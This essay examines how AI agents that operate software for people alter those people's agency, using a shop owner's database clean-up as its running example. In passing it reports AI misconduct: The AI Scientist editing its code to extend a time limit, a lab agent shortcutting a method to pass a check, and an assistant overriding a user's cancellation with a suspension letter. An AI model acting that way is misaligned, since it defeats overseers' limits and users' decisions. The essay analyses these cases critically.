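# How people's agency changes when AI stands between them and their tools

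## From using tools to instructing an AI that uses them

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a goal in ordinary language, turns it into a plan and carries out the plan in several steps by operating other software. When someone asks an agent to book a flight or tidy a spreadsheet, the agent operates the booking site or the spreadsheet, and the person reads the result. This affects the person's agency, meaning the capacity to set goals and achieve them through actions one understands and can direct, but it is not obvious whether it increases or reduces that capacity. People can get results from tools they never learned to use, but they may also know less about what the agent did for them.

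The underlying tool is the software, database, instrument or machine in which the work happens. An AI layer is an AI system that takes a person's request, then chooses and performs the operations on the underlying tools. In 2026 the AI layer is usually an agent. A chatbot that only answers questions isn't an AI layer, because the person still has to act on the answer.

Since graphical screens arrived, most people have worked by direct manipulation, which means clicking, dragging and typing on objects they can see. In the 1990s, researchers who worried about the growing complexity of software proposed interface agents, intermediaries that issue commands on the user's behalf (Shome, Krishnan and Das, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, 2025). Microsoft's animated assistant Clippy was an early attempt, built on fixed rules, and few people used it. Large language models, which are trained on vast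 amounts of text and can write both prose and commands, made interface agents practical. By 2025, Shome and colleagues had collected 102 products sold as AI agents. Some were advertised for writing documents or building websites, some for analysis and advice, and some for operating other software for the user.

### One task, three arrangements

Suppose a shop owner has nine thousand customer records in a database and wants to clear out the old ones. The database has one table for customers and another for their orders.

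If she works in the database directly, she writes commands in SQL, the standard language for databases. If she is careful, she first lists the customers who match a condition such as `last_order < '2023-12-05'` and checks the list, where she might notice a hotel that buys from her every four years. Only then does she run a delete command with the same condition. The deletion may fail because the orders table still refers to those customers, in which case she has to decide what to do with their orders. She needs to know SQL, the layout of the tables and how to restore a backup. If she leaves the condition out of the delete command, she empties the whole table.

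With a menu-based customer-management program, she avoids most of this because the programmers wrote the SQL, and she does not need to know that tables exist. She opens the customer screen, sets a filter for "no purchase since", picks a date and presses Delete. A confirmation box shows that 2,140 records will be removed. But she can do only what the programmers anticipated. If they built no filter for customers who still owe money, she has to go through the list by hand.

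With an agent, a user can type "clear out the old customer records" and wait. She hasn't specified a date, a filter, or whether to delete or archive the records, so she leaves those decisions to the agent. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh call this delegated discretion, meaning that the user hands over both the work and the judgment of how to pursue the goal.

### From request to effect

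An agent of this sort passes the shop owner's sentence through its two parts: a language model and what Passi and Singh call an action layer, which lets the model's output trigger actions in other systems.

The model receives her request together with text she probably never sees: standing instructions from the company that built the product, its developers' descriptions of the available tools, and possibly notes from earlier sessions. The model's interpretation depends on all of it. For example, it might take "old" to mean "no order in three years". The agent might ask her whether that is right, or it might carry on without asking.

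The AI then makes a plan: find the matching records, check for unpaid invoices, save a copy, delete the originals and report back. Some products show the plan and wait for the user, while others start work at once. Chris Downs of the UK government's AI Studio studied how people act for others through interviews with carers, advisers, teachers and birth doulas. Downs reports in *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems* that exploration often comes before action in these relationships, and concludes that software agents should give users separate times and places for planning and for doing.

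A language model produces only text, so it can't carry out the plan on the database by itself. The developers therefore give it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names the tool and fills in the inputs, for instance `run_query` and a line of SQL. An ordinary program reads the call, checks it against the agent's permissions, runs it and returns the result to the model as more text. The model uses that result to write the next call, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message instead.

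If the agent has no direct connection to the database, it can work through the menus of the shop's old program, which was built for people. In the loop that Shome and colleagues describe, a model reads the state of the screen and generates a command, which a controller then executes by imitating a person's mouse and keyboard.

Because each result feeds the next call, the agent can change its plan as it works. If the deletion fails because of the linked orders, the agent could stop and report the problem, archive the customers instead, or delete the orders too, which would complete the request but destroy the shop's sales history. Something similar happened in research in 2024, when the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system meant to run whole scientific projects, and set time limits on its experiments. According to Passi and Singh, when experiments ran over, the system tried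 to edit the code to extend the limit, though it should have made the experiment faster.

When an AI working for a business owner deletes customer records from her database, the effect is the same as if she had typed the commands herself. If the database also supplies her mailing list and loyalty scheme, the customers disappear from those too.

Finally, the agent reports that it has removed 2,140 inactive customers and saved a backup. The model generates this report, and it can be wrong about what is in the database. Most agent products also keep a trace, a log of the calls and their results. To check the report, the owner must read the trace or open the tables, which requires some of the knowledge she was supposed to be able to do without by using the agent.

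Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asked for and what the agent did. The term is useful because it separates mistakes in turning a goal into a plan from mistakes in carrying out the plan. An agent makes the first kind when it picks a cut-off date the owner would never have chosen, and doing the later steps perfectly won't correct it. It makes the second kind when its query misses half the records.

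A person can step in at several points. A process has a human in the loop if someone must approve, correct or supply something before it continues. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that it "requests permission before taking actions of consequence". In the shop, the program around the model would hold back the delete call and show the owner a confirmation box. The box could look just like the one in the menu program, but there she had set the filter herself and knew what she was confirming.

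### Older research on people and machines

All of this is at least partly familiar to people who study work with machines, and much of the vocabulary for thinking about agents comes from their ideas.

Human factors is the study of how people perform with machines, including what they notice, how fast they react, and where they make mistakes. It developed around military aviation. During the Second World War, pilots of the B-17 bomber kept retracting the landing gear after touchdown when they meant to raise the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls were side by side and felt alike. Putting a small wheel on the end of the landing gear control and a flap-shaped wedge on the flap control solved the problem. Researchers in the field still look for the cause of an error in the design before blaming the operator. They later began to study people whose job is to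 watch a machine that mostly runs itself.

Sociotechnical systems research, which began with studies of British coal mining around 1950, treats people and machinery as one system. Researchers applying it to the shop would look beyond the owner at her screen to the assistant who used to maintain the records and knew which silent customers were worth keeping, and to whoever answers the phone when one of those customers calls about an order that has vanished.

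The engineering concept of supervisory control closely fits the chain from request to effect. In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell at MIT studied how someone on Earth might operate a mechanical arm on the Moon. A radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to go there and back, so an operator who steers the arm directly has to make a small movement, wait to see it, and make another. They proposed that the operator send the machine a short-range goal and let it reach that goal using its own sensors. A control loop is the cycle of measuring, comparing the measurement with an aim, acting and measuring again, as a thermostat does with nobody present. Supervisory control is Sheridan's term for directing a machine that runs its own control loop.

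Sheridan gave the supervisor five jobs: planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when needed and learning from the outcome. The shop owner has all five, even if she has noticed only the instructing. Sheridan's description doesn't fit her perfectly, because the AI has to interpret her instructions, whereas a pilot gives an autopilot an exact altitude in feet.

### How far agents have come

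METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by their time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks and estimated each model's horizon. In the simplest version, a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the horizon, at which the chance is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Task length means human working time, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish or fail a ten-hour task in much less time.

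METR (2026) estimates that the longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months. They also found that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

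Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

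Agents do less well where success is hard to check. METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR has seen improvement, however, and rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave real tasks from its own office to six models, including the two that lead its index of capabilities. None met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

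OpenAI's staff are probably as far along in delegating work to AI as anyone. Its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In November the company published figures on the agents' success rates, which EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, agents finished 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. By type of work, estimated success ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that serves them to users.

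Those rates seem inconsistent with a 27-hour horizon, and Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap. Training may explain part of it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer, and it can't do that for much ordinary work, including the shop owner's. A program can verify that 2,140 rows are gone, but not that they were the right ones to remove.

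Many US employees use AI at work, but far fewer use it daily. In the third quarter of 2026, a Gallup survey found that 53% used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). A two-year study by Gallup and two partners put weekly use at 28% (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). Frequent users told Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, though most reported no change in mental effort. These figures cover AI use in general, so the share of workers who let an agent operate their tools is presumably smaller.

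For people who instruct an AI agent to use their tools, the open questions are what they can now accomplish, how much of it they decide, and how much they understand. It also matters whether they could still do the work if the agent were unavailable, and whether they should answer for what it did with their tools.

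## How an AI layer differs from earlier software abstractions

The shop owner's menu program already stood between her and the database, and the database between her and the disk. Each is an abstraction, an interface that lets someone use a system without knowing its details. Programmers have worked on top of such layers since the 1950s and have mostly been glad to have them. Many now see AI agents as the next layer. If they are right, people who hand their tools to an agent have fairly little to worry about.

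### What earlier layers offer

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into the instructions a processor runs. A programmer who writes `total = price + tax` doesn't have to decide where in the processor to keep the three numbers. An operating system lets people save a file in a folder, although the disk holds only scattered blocks of bits. With SQL, a shop owner describes the records she wants, and the database determines how to find them.

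Each of these layers comes with a contract, a stated rule for what the user's input means. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, calls the compiler's contract semantic preservation. The compiler may rearrange the work as long as the program still does what the programmer wrote. If it doesn't, the compiler has a bug. These layers also behave the same way each time, and people can inspect what they do. A C programmer can read the instructions the compiler produced, and most databases will display a query plan, the list of steps for finding the records.

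Joel Spolsky's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) holds that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky," meaning that they never completely hide the details beneath them. In one of his examples, a SQL query asks for records where a = b and b = c. Adding "and a = c" changes nothing logically, because it follows from the other two conditions, yet on some database servers it made the query run dramatically faster. To understand why, someone who knows only SQL has to open the query plan and learn how the database searches, which SQL was meant to make unnecessary. Spolsky concluded that abstractions save people time working but not time learning.

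Tsai (2002), in *Leaky Abstractions*, objected that an abstraction can't fail because it is like a specification. Either the software doesn't meet the specification, or the person chose the wrong one for the job. The slow query is a case of the second kind, since the server returned the right records and SQL doesn't guarantee speed. This distinction is helpful for sorting failures, but only when there is a specification.

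### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

A layer can work as specified and still be hard to use. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gaps between a person and a system. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person wants and the actions needed to get it, and the gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system displays and the person's judgment of whether those actions worked. Both gulfs are wide for a shop owner who doesn't know SQL. The menu program narrows them by letting her set a filter and see the matching customers.

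With an agent, she can type the first sentence that comes to mind, but this narrows the gulf of execution only if the sentence conveys what she wants. The gulf of evaluation may widen. In one test that Passi and Singh describe, researchers asked a team of five software agents which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a 7,230-word log to arrive at an answer of two city names.

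Hutchins and colleagues also distinguished interfaces built as a conversation from those built as a model world. In a conversation, the user and the system exchange descriptions of things the user can't see. In a model world, the user acts on the things themselves, or on pictures that behave like them. For example, dragging a file to the bin removes it from the folder. Most interfaces before 1985 were conversations, with typed commands and printed replies. AI agents bring back the conversational interface, with much more fluent English.

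### The argument that AI is just another layer

Grady Booch, a software engineer at IBM who helped create a standard notation for designing programs, compares AI coding tools to the arrival of compilers in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering*. The argument behind the comparison has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier layers hid detail, and people gained.
2. An AI layer hides detail in the same way.
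3. So people will gain again.

Earlier software abstractions took over detailed work that programmers used to do themselves. Willison (2026) quotes D. Richard Hipp, who created the database SQLite, on the programmers companies once paid to write data searches in COBOL, an early business language. SQL reduced each of those programs to a short specification. Hipp adds that the programmers didn't disappear, but their job changed. Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, recalls colleagues who used to check the assembly code, the low-level instructions, that their compilers produced. Over time they came to trust the compiler and stopped checking. Dash thinks programmers may soon treat all code that way. Few programmers now learn assembly, so some skill was lost, but hardly anyone wants to go back.

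Dash's colleagues had a reason to stop checking that may not apply to an AI layer, though. The compiler followed fixed rules, so each check was evidence about how it would handle the next thousand programs. If an AI layer lacks such rules, a hundred good results are still evidence, but weaker, closer to an employee's record than to a machine's test results. So the argument depends on the second premise.

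### "Remove inactive customers"

A person writing in ordinary language leaves things out, usually without noticing. Suppose the shop owner types "remove inactive customers". Before anything can happen, someone or something has to settle at least the following:

| Choice left open | With a query | With the menu program | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as activity: orders only, or also phone calls and requests for quotes | The owner, by naming a column | The programmers, when they built the filter | The agent |
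| How long a customer must have been silent | The owner types a date | The owner picks a date | The agent, unless it asks |
| Whether customers who have never ordered are inactive | SQL's rule for empty values, unless the owner overrides it | The programmers | The agent |
| Delete, archive or just mark the record | The owner, by choosing a command | The owner, among the buttons the programmers supplied | The agent, within the tools its developers supplied |
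| What to do with customers who have unpaid invoices | The owner, if she thinks of it | The programmers, if they built a safeguard; otherwise the owner, by hand | The agent, if it checks |
| What to do with past orders | The owner, perhaps after the database refuses a deletion | The programmers | The agent |

If just four of these choices have three reasonable answers each, her three words describe 81 different jobs.

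With SQL, she might write `UPDATE customers SET status = 'archived' WHERE last_order < '2023-12-05' AND balance_due = 0`. The query shows that she chose to archive customers rather than delete them, and to leave out anyone who has ordered since 5 December 2023 or who owes money. Because she archives the customers, their orders can stay where they are.

But she has also made a choice she may never have thought about. Customers who registered but never bought anything have an empty `last_order`. In SQL, comparing an empty value with a date gives neither true nor false, so the command skips these customers, and the most inactive people stay in the database. Writing the query herself therefore doesn't guarantee that she made every choice knowingly. Still, the rule is in the manual and works the same way every time, so she can allow for it once she has run into it.

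The menu program's programmers made many of these choices years earlier for every shop that bought the software, and they may have guessed badly about hers. If they blocked the deletion of anyone with an open invoice, she'll find out the first time she tries it, and the program will still block it next year.

An agent makes choices while the job runs and can consult the shop owner's records as it does, which can be an advantage. It might notice that a hotel buys every four years and keep it on file, where a simple date filter would delete it. But it might also decide that an unpaid invoice from 2022 is a hopeless debt and delete it with the customer, so the shop loses its record of money it could have collected. Unless the agent asks her first or tells her afterwards, the owner won't know there was a decision to make.

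She can take the choices back by typing a more detailed request, such as "Archive anyone with no order since 5 December 2023, except people who owe money, and include those who have never ordered." To write this, she has to think through everything she would have needed for the SQL except the syntax.

### Dijkstra's objection to programming in ordinary language

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought formal syntax helped people program. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), he rejected the idea that letting people instruct machines in their native language simply moves work from the person to the machine. He argued that communicating across an interface is also work, and that a badly chosen interface can add to it on both sides. He preferred narrow interfaces, which let only a few well-defined things through. He wrote that the ease of ordinary language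 comes down to the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". Formal notation rules out a great deal of nonsense because its users have to follow a few simple rules.

He claimed that Greek mathematics stalled because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that progress resumed when Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz designed symbols. That history is very compressed, but the narrower point about symbols is hard to dispute, because schoolchildren now do algebra that once took exceptional ability.

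Dijkstra was wrong about how hard it would be to build machines that take instructions in ordinary language. He guessed that if computing had begun with such machines, making the interface usable might have taken a few thousand years. Large language models arrived within fifty years of his note, and people with no training in programming do useful work with them.

Dijkstra was more nearly right about the need for formal languages. He predicted that people who started from ordinary language would have to work their way back to a well-defined formal system. *From Abstraction to Action* (2026) makes a similar proposal, for small languages that are each designed for one kind of task, as SQL is for databases. The paper has a model write a program for each instruction for colouring a board of hexagons, where a short phrase can stand for many separate moves, and argues that even ordinary code may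 not be enough.

In an earlier note on a compiler that accepted plain English, Dijkstra worried that someone checking a program who understood the problem but not programming would see familiar words, recognise the problem and be satisfied. The shop owner is in that position when she reads "removed 2,140 inactive customers". She knows what she means by "inactive", and may not notice if the AI used a different definition.

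### When the same request leads to different actions

Repeatability is also a problem for the second premise. duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* quotes Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, as saying that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs. He can't save a prompt and expect the same from a language model. As Trail of Bits points out, a model asked to "add error handling" might catch exceptions one day and write to a log the next. Turning off the randomness in the model's output doesn't fully solve this, because the provider's updates also change its behaviour.

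The problem persists when people turn prompts into something more like a programming language. *Imprompt* (2026) describes one such attempt, with two compilers that can behave differently on the same program. It therefore leaves open in what sense the compilers implement one language rather than two.

Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, replies that computers are already full of unpredictable parts, and engineers get reliable systems out of them by adding layers that check for errors. For example, the internet's basic protocol, IP, can lose messages or deliver them in the wrong order. Spolsky describes how a second protocol, TCP, resends missing pieces and puts everything in sequence.

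Haldar is right that variation isn't a fault in itself. A database may run the same query differently from one day to the next, but its contract fixes which records come back, so the variation doesn't affect the result. TCP can hide IP's failures because a program can check whether a message arrived intact, but no program can check whether the right customers were removed until someone has written down which ones those are. Haldar's remedies include clear, detailed specifications, and the shop owner hasn't supplied one.

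### Delegated action and delegated discretion

An agent that gave the same result every time could still choose the wrong customers every time. For Passi and Singh, the main difference is what the person hands over. They use the term "delegated action" when a person hands over only the performance of a task, as a driver does with an airbag. Someone who instructs an agent also delegates discretion. Their diagram of an agent puts interpreting the goal and planning under discretion, and carrying out the steps under action.

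Some earlier software also chooses how to do a task. A database chooses its query plan, and a navigation app chooses a route. The database's choice matters less because every plan it may use returns the same records. Such choices affect a person's agency when different ways of doing the task lead to results that she would judge differently.

One example comes from the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed. The scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the numbers fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A database instructed to average the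 speeds of all the flies can't substitute one fly for the group.

### Replies from people who accept the comparison

Lema (2026), in *You Never Controlled Your Code. AI Just Made That Obvious*, argues that programmers never had the control they fear losing, because compilers rewrote their programs, processors reordered the instructions, and operating systems interrupted them. These changes were real, but most happened within contracts that protected the result.

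A compiler's hidden choices do sometimes matter. Some cryptographic code has to take the same time whatever password or key it handles, because an attacker who can measure the difference can work out the secret. Most programming languages don't let programmers require this, so a compiler could make the code faster but insecure without breaking any rule. Security programmers therefore wrote those parts in assembly. Trail of Bits has since extended a widely used compiler toolkit so that it also preserves timing. Engineers could add timing to the compiler's contract, but a request to an AI such as "remove inactive customers" has no contract to extend.

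Another reply is that managers have always relied on other people's discretion. The shop owner could give the same three words to a human assistant, who would face the same choices, and nobody would conclude that she had lost control of her shop. I think this is a good defence of using agents, but anyone who makes it has to give up the second premise.

A hotel owner who relies on a human assistant draws on what people know about delegating to other people, and the history of compilers is of little further help. The assistant may also have learned about the hotel by working there for five years, whereas an AI agent has only the records, its instructions and any notes it has kept.

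A third reply, with more practical force, is that an agent can write code that the user keeps. *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development* advises against asking a language model to calculate something that ordinary code could, but accepts asking it to write that code, preferably more than once. In the shop, the agent would write the archiving query and the owner would keep it. The choices would then be fixed and visible, and she could run the same query every December. She would regain a contract and repeatable behaviour, provided that she or someone she trusts can read SQL.

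Judging an AI's work can take expertise. Trail of Bits describes a developer whose copy of Vendetect, a tool for detecting copied code, kept crashing. The developer asked the AI model Claude for help, and Claude attributed the crash to a complicated function and rewrote it. The crash went away, but the tool now produced no output. Vendetect's author ran the tests, saw them fail and traced the crash to two files whose names differed only in a capital letter. The original function had been fine, but Claude's explanation had seemed plausible even to Vendetect's author.

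*Djinnlang* (2026) shows what it would take for a language model to work as a true compiler. The programmer writes only a specification of what each function should do, and the model writes the code along with a proof that the specification is unambiguous. A separate program checks the proofs. The model then has no leeway over what the program means, and nobody needs to read the code. However, the process is still expensive, and the programmer has to write an unambiguous specification.

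Dash's proposal has more safeguards than the comparison with compilers suggests. Dash wants teams to test AI-written software with people as well as programs, and to name someone accountable for those tests. Programmers rarely arrange anything like that for a compiler's output. Fowler (2026) reports in *Fragments* that the consultancy Thoughtworks ran a retreat on the future of software, where one of the main findings was that verification has replaced writing code as the bottleneck.

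### The 1997 debate and what users do now

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of MIT debated much of this at two conferences in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Shneiderman, who had coined the term direct manipulation, wanted people to see what they were working on, predict what would happen and take responsibility for it. One of his examples plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders on a single screen. Some odd lines looked like a software bug but turned out to be groups of young people arrested together in drug raids. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate what people notice in a tenth of a second.

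Maes answered that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, that most new users had no training, and that people with too much to do have to delegate. She wouldn't fix her own car even if it had a perfect interface for fixing the engine. She doesn't mind giving a mechanic control over the details, as long as the job is done reasonably well. But she said that agents complement direct manipulation, and that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted clever adaptation beneath the surface if the interface stayed predictable. By the end, they disagreed about which users and tasks to design for more than about design itself.

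A 2025 study by Shome and colleagues was a fair test of both sides. It observed 31 people who had never used an agent as they planned holidays, made slides and budgeted a stipend with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Maes was right that untrained people could delegate and would like it. Participants mostly completed the tasks, and one said, "I just want the thing done." The agents' average usability ratings ranged from 69.2 to 90.6 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task.

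The findings also support Shneiderman's concern about predictability. Participants couldn't tell what a prompt would set off, and some hesitated to send one, which the researchers call "prompt gambling". One complained that the agent never asked whether he wanted one bed or two. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, and many didn't realise anything had gone wrong when Operator froze. Several wanted to edit the slides themselves or pick their own flights, because their preferences were too complex to put into words. This supports Maes's recommendation to combine an agent with a good direct interface.

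The study was small, used tasks the researchers knew were doable, and tested agents from 2025. Newer agents freeze less often and probably guess better, but they still have to guess when a user leaves out something she didn't know was relevant. High usability ratings don't rule out this problem, since a user can be very satisfied with an agent that made choices she never noticed.

Unlike today's products, Maes also limited her work to tasks where mistakes do little harm, because she expected it to be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Her example of a mistake was an agent recommending a web page that the user didn't care for.

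## What agency consists of, and which parts can rise while others fall

A shop owner who asks an AI to "remove inactive customers" does something she couldn't have done in SQL, but she may never learn which customers it removed. Whether she has more or less agency as a result depends on how agency is defined, and philosophers, psychologists, economists and sociologists have defined it in ways that lead to different answers in her case.

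### Four accounts of agency

*Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (Özaltun, 2016) describes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's thesis in *Intention* (1957) as the claim that someone who does something intentionally knows she is doing it. Stout (2018) adds that for Anscombe this knowledge doesn't come from observation or only after the act. For example, a woman making tea doesn't have to watch her hands to know what she is doing.

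Anscombe called this practical knowledge and illustrated it with two lists. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The encyclopedia entry *Intention* (Thompson, 1998) explains that if the list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. When the shop owner uses an AI agent, she starts out like the shopper but can end up like the detective, reading a log to find out what happened in her own database.

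Anscombe also held that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. The owner intentionally clears out old records, but she doesn't intentionally delete the record of the hotel that buys from her every four years, even though the same command does both.

Some cases are awkward for the thesis. Someone painting a wall yellow seems to need to look at the wall to know that it is turning yellow. In Donald Davidson's counterexample, a man presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten carbon copies. He doesn't know whether he is succeeding, but if all ten come out, he made them intentionally. If Davidson is right, the owner can intentionally clear out her records without being sure that the agent has done it. Still, Davidson's writer knows how he is trying to make the copies, and he can press harder.

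*Conceptualizing Agency* (2025) applies Anscombe's idea to AI tools and argues that these tools may weaken people's practical knowledge, because an AI system can't take part in the exchange of reasons through which people make sense of what they do. But an AI agent can produce a sentence such as "I removed this customer because the last order was in 2021." This may or may not count as giving a reason, but the owner can at least use it to spot a mistake.

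In *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior* (Bandura, 2007), the psychologist Albert Bandura lists four properties of human agency. People form intentions and plans, look ahead to likely outcomes, hold their conduct to personal standards, and reflect on whether their abilities and actions are up to the task. This kind of self-direction doesn't require them to understand the machinery they use. A driver can control a car with the wheel and pedals without knowing anything about the combustion that moves it. Bandura meant this as an analogy for how people direct their own brains, but it also applies to most tools.

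The analogy may not hold for an AI layer, because it depends on people knowing what their actions will do. A driver knows what will happen when she turns the wheel, and Bandura says people exercise this kind of control through activities they know are connected with particular outcomes. The owner who types three words to an agent knows much less about what will follow.

Bandura also gave beliefs a large role. People who don't believe they can bring about what they want have little incentive to try, or to keep going when it gets difficult. On his account, feeling capable influences what people attempt next.

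The economist Amartya Sen defines a person's agency as her freedom to pursue goals she has reason to value, including goals that do nothing for her own comfort. He distinguishes control over a procedure from effective power over the result. If a town drains a malarial swamp because its residents want it gone, they gain effective power over their health even if they do none of the digging. By this standard, the owner gains from an AI agent that leaves the database as she would have wanted it, no matter who chose the steps, but not from one that deletes the hotel.

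For the sociologist Bruno Latour, an actor is anything that makes a difference to what happens. *Agents without Agency*, by Timaite and Castelle, quotes his complaint that limiting action to people with intentions leaves no room for a hammer or a door closer. By his definition, the owner, the agent, the database and the company that wrote the agent's instructions would all be actors in the clean-up, and it would make little sense to ask how much agency she has on her own.

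This is useful for tracing how the hotel came to disappear, but less useful for deciding whether the owner could have prevented it or whether someone should apologise to the hotel. Timaite and Castelle cite the sociologist Monica Casper's objection that attributing agency to things can deflect attention from the people who are accountable. They suspect that companies selling AI agents could benefit from this.

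The accounts differ most on a person who gets what she wants by means she doesn't understand. Sen can count this as agency, while Anscombe would ask what she knows she is doing. Bandura would ask whether she set the standard and is checking the result against it.

### Six parts

A definition that picked one of these accounts would settle the question about AI agents in advance. It is more informative to take from them six things that can change separately:

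- Reach is what a person can bring about with whatever help she has. This is close to Sen's effective power.
- Choice of ends is whether the goals are her own and she has reason to value them.
- Control of means is whether she can direct how someone or something pursues the goal, including stopping it.
- Understanding is knowing what is happening on her behalf, under the descriptions that matter to her. Anscombe's hotel-deleting owner lacks it.
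- Ability to act without the layer is what she could still do if the AI were unavailable. Latour's view suggests asking this, because if people act in combination with things, removing one of the things shows how much depended on it.
- Sense of agency is her feeling that she causes and controls what happens.

Unlike the other parts of agency, the sense of agency can be wrong about the rest. It still belongs on the list because, as Bandura argued, people act on it. The parts can't sensibly be added into a single score, since the same person might gladly give up control of the means for greater reach in her bookkeeping but refuse that trade in a letter to her daughter.

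### Four cases

People relied on others to act for them long before AI. The cases below include three human arrangements and one with an agent:

| | Minister with officials | Disabled person with an assistant | Manager of translators | User approving a plan she can't read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Very wide | Much wider than without the assistant | Wide | Wide |
| Choice of ends | Yes, within the government's programme | Yes | Yes, within the firm's business | Partly, because the agent fills in what she left open |
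| Control of means | Partial: can question and overrule | Close, from moment to moment | Partial: sets standards, hires, orders checks | Can only accept or refuse |
| Understanding | Reasons and main effects, few details | Full | The process, but not the texts | Little beyond her own request |
| Ability to act without help | Little | Little or none for these tasks | None, and never had it | None |
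| Sense of agency | Usually strong | Strong if the assistant follows her lead | Strong for the project, weak for the wording | Possibly strong, because she pressed the button |

A disabled woman who can't use her hands tells an assistant which vegetables to buy and how finely to chop them, and tastes the soup before deciding whether to add more salt. She couldn't make the soup alone, but it would be strange to deny that she is cooking it. The disabled activists who started the independent living movement in California around 1970 similarly defined independence as control over one's help and one's life. A person can have agency without doing everything unaided. If the assistant starts buying what he thinks is good for her, she loses control and perhaps her choice of ends, even though she eats just as well.

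A minister who orders shorter hospital waiting times depends on officials to find out what causes the delays and draft a plan. She understands the reasons for the plan, and can ask an official why it favours evening clinics over new wards. The officials also influence what she wants by choosing which options she sees, so even her choice of goals is less independent than it looks.

The manager runs a translation firm and reads no Japanese. She never had that skill, so she hasn't lost it by working through others, but she depends on people who have it. She has a second translator check important contracts, and clients complain if a manual makes no sense. Both give her grounds for trusting text she can't read.

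The shop owner looking at forty lines of SQL and an Approve button lacks a skill, just as the manager does, but the manager has independent ways to find out whether the work is good. The owner can reject the command but has no basis for deciding whether to. She could get one by having the agent list the affected customers in plain words, or by running the command on a copy of the database first.

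Being able to read the plan doesn't guarantee control either. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, ran an experiment with 360 people in which an assistant was supposed to write a cancellation letter. In one version, the assistant relied on what it had inferred from earlier conversation and wrote a suspension letter instead. Of the participants who received this letter, 75% sent it. Some may have come to prefer suspension, but 11 of the senders said they still wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent did what they had asked. Counting completed tasks would therefore give a higher score to the assistant that changed the user's decision than to the one that openly resisted.

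### Measuring the sense of agency

People can feel in control when they aren't, and can fail to feel in control when they are, as *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out. Psychologists distinguish two forms of the sense of agency. The feeling of agency accompanies an action without reflection, while a judgement of agency is what a person concludes when she considers whether she caused something. Researchers can collect judgements with a rating scale. They most often measure the feeling through intentional binding, an effect Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002.

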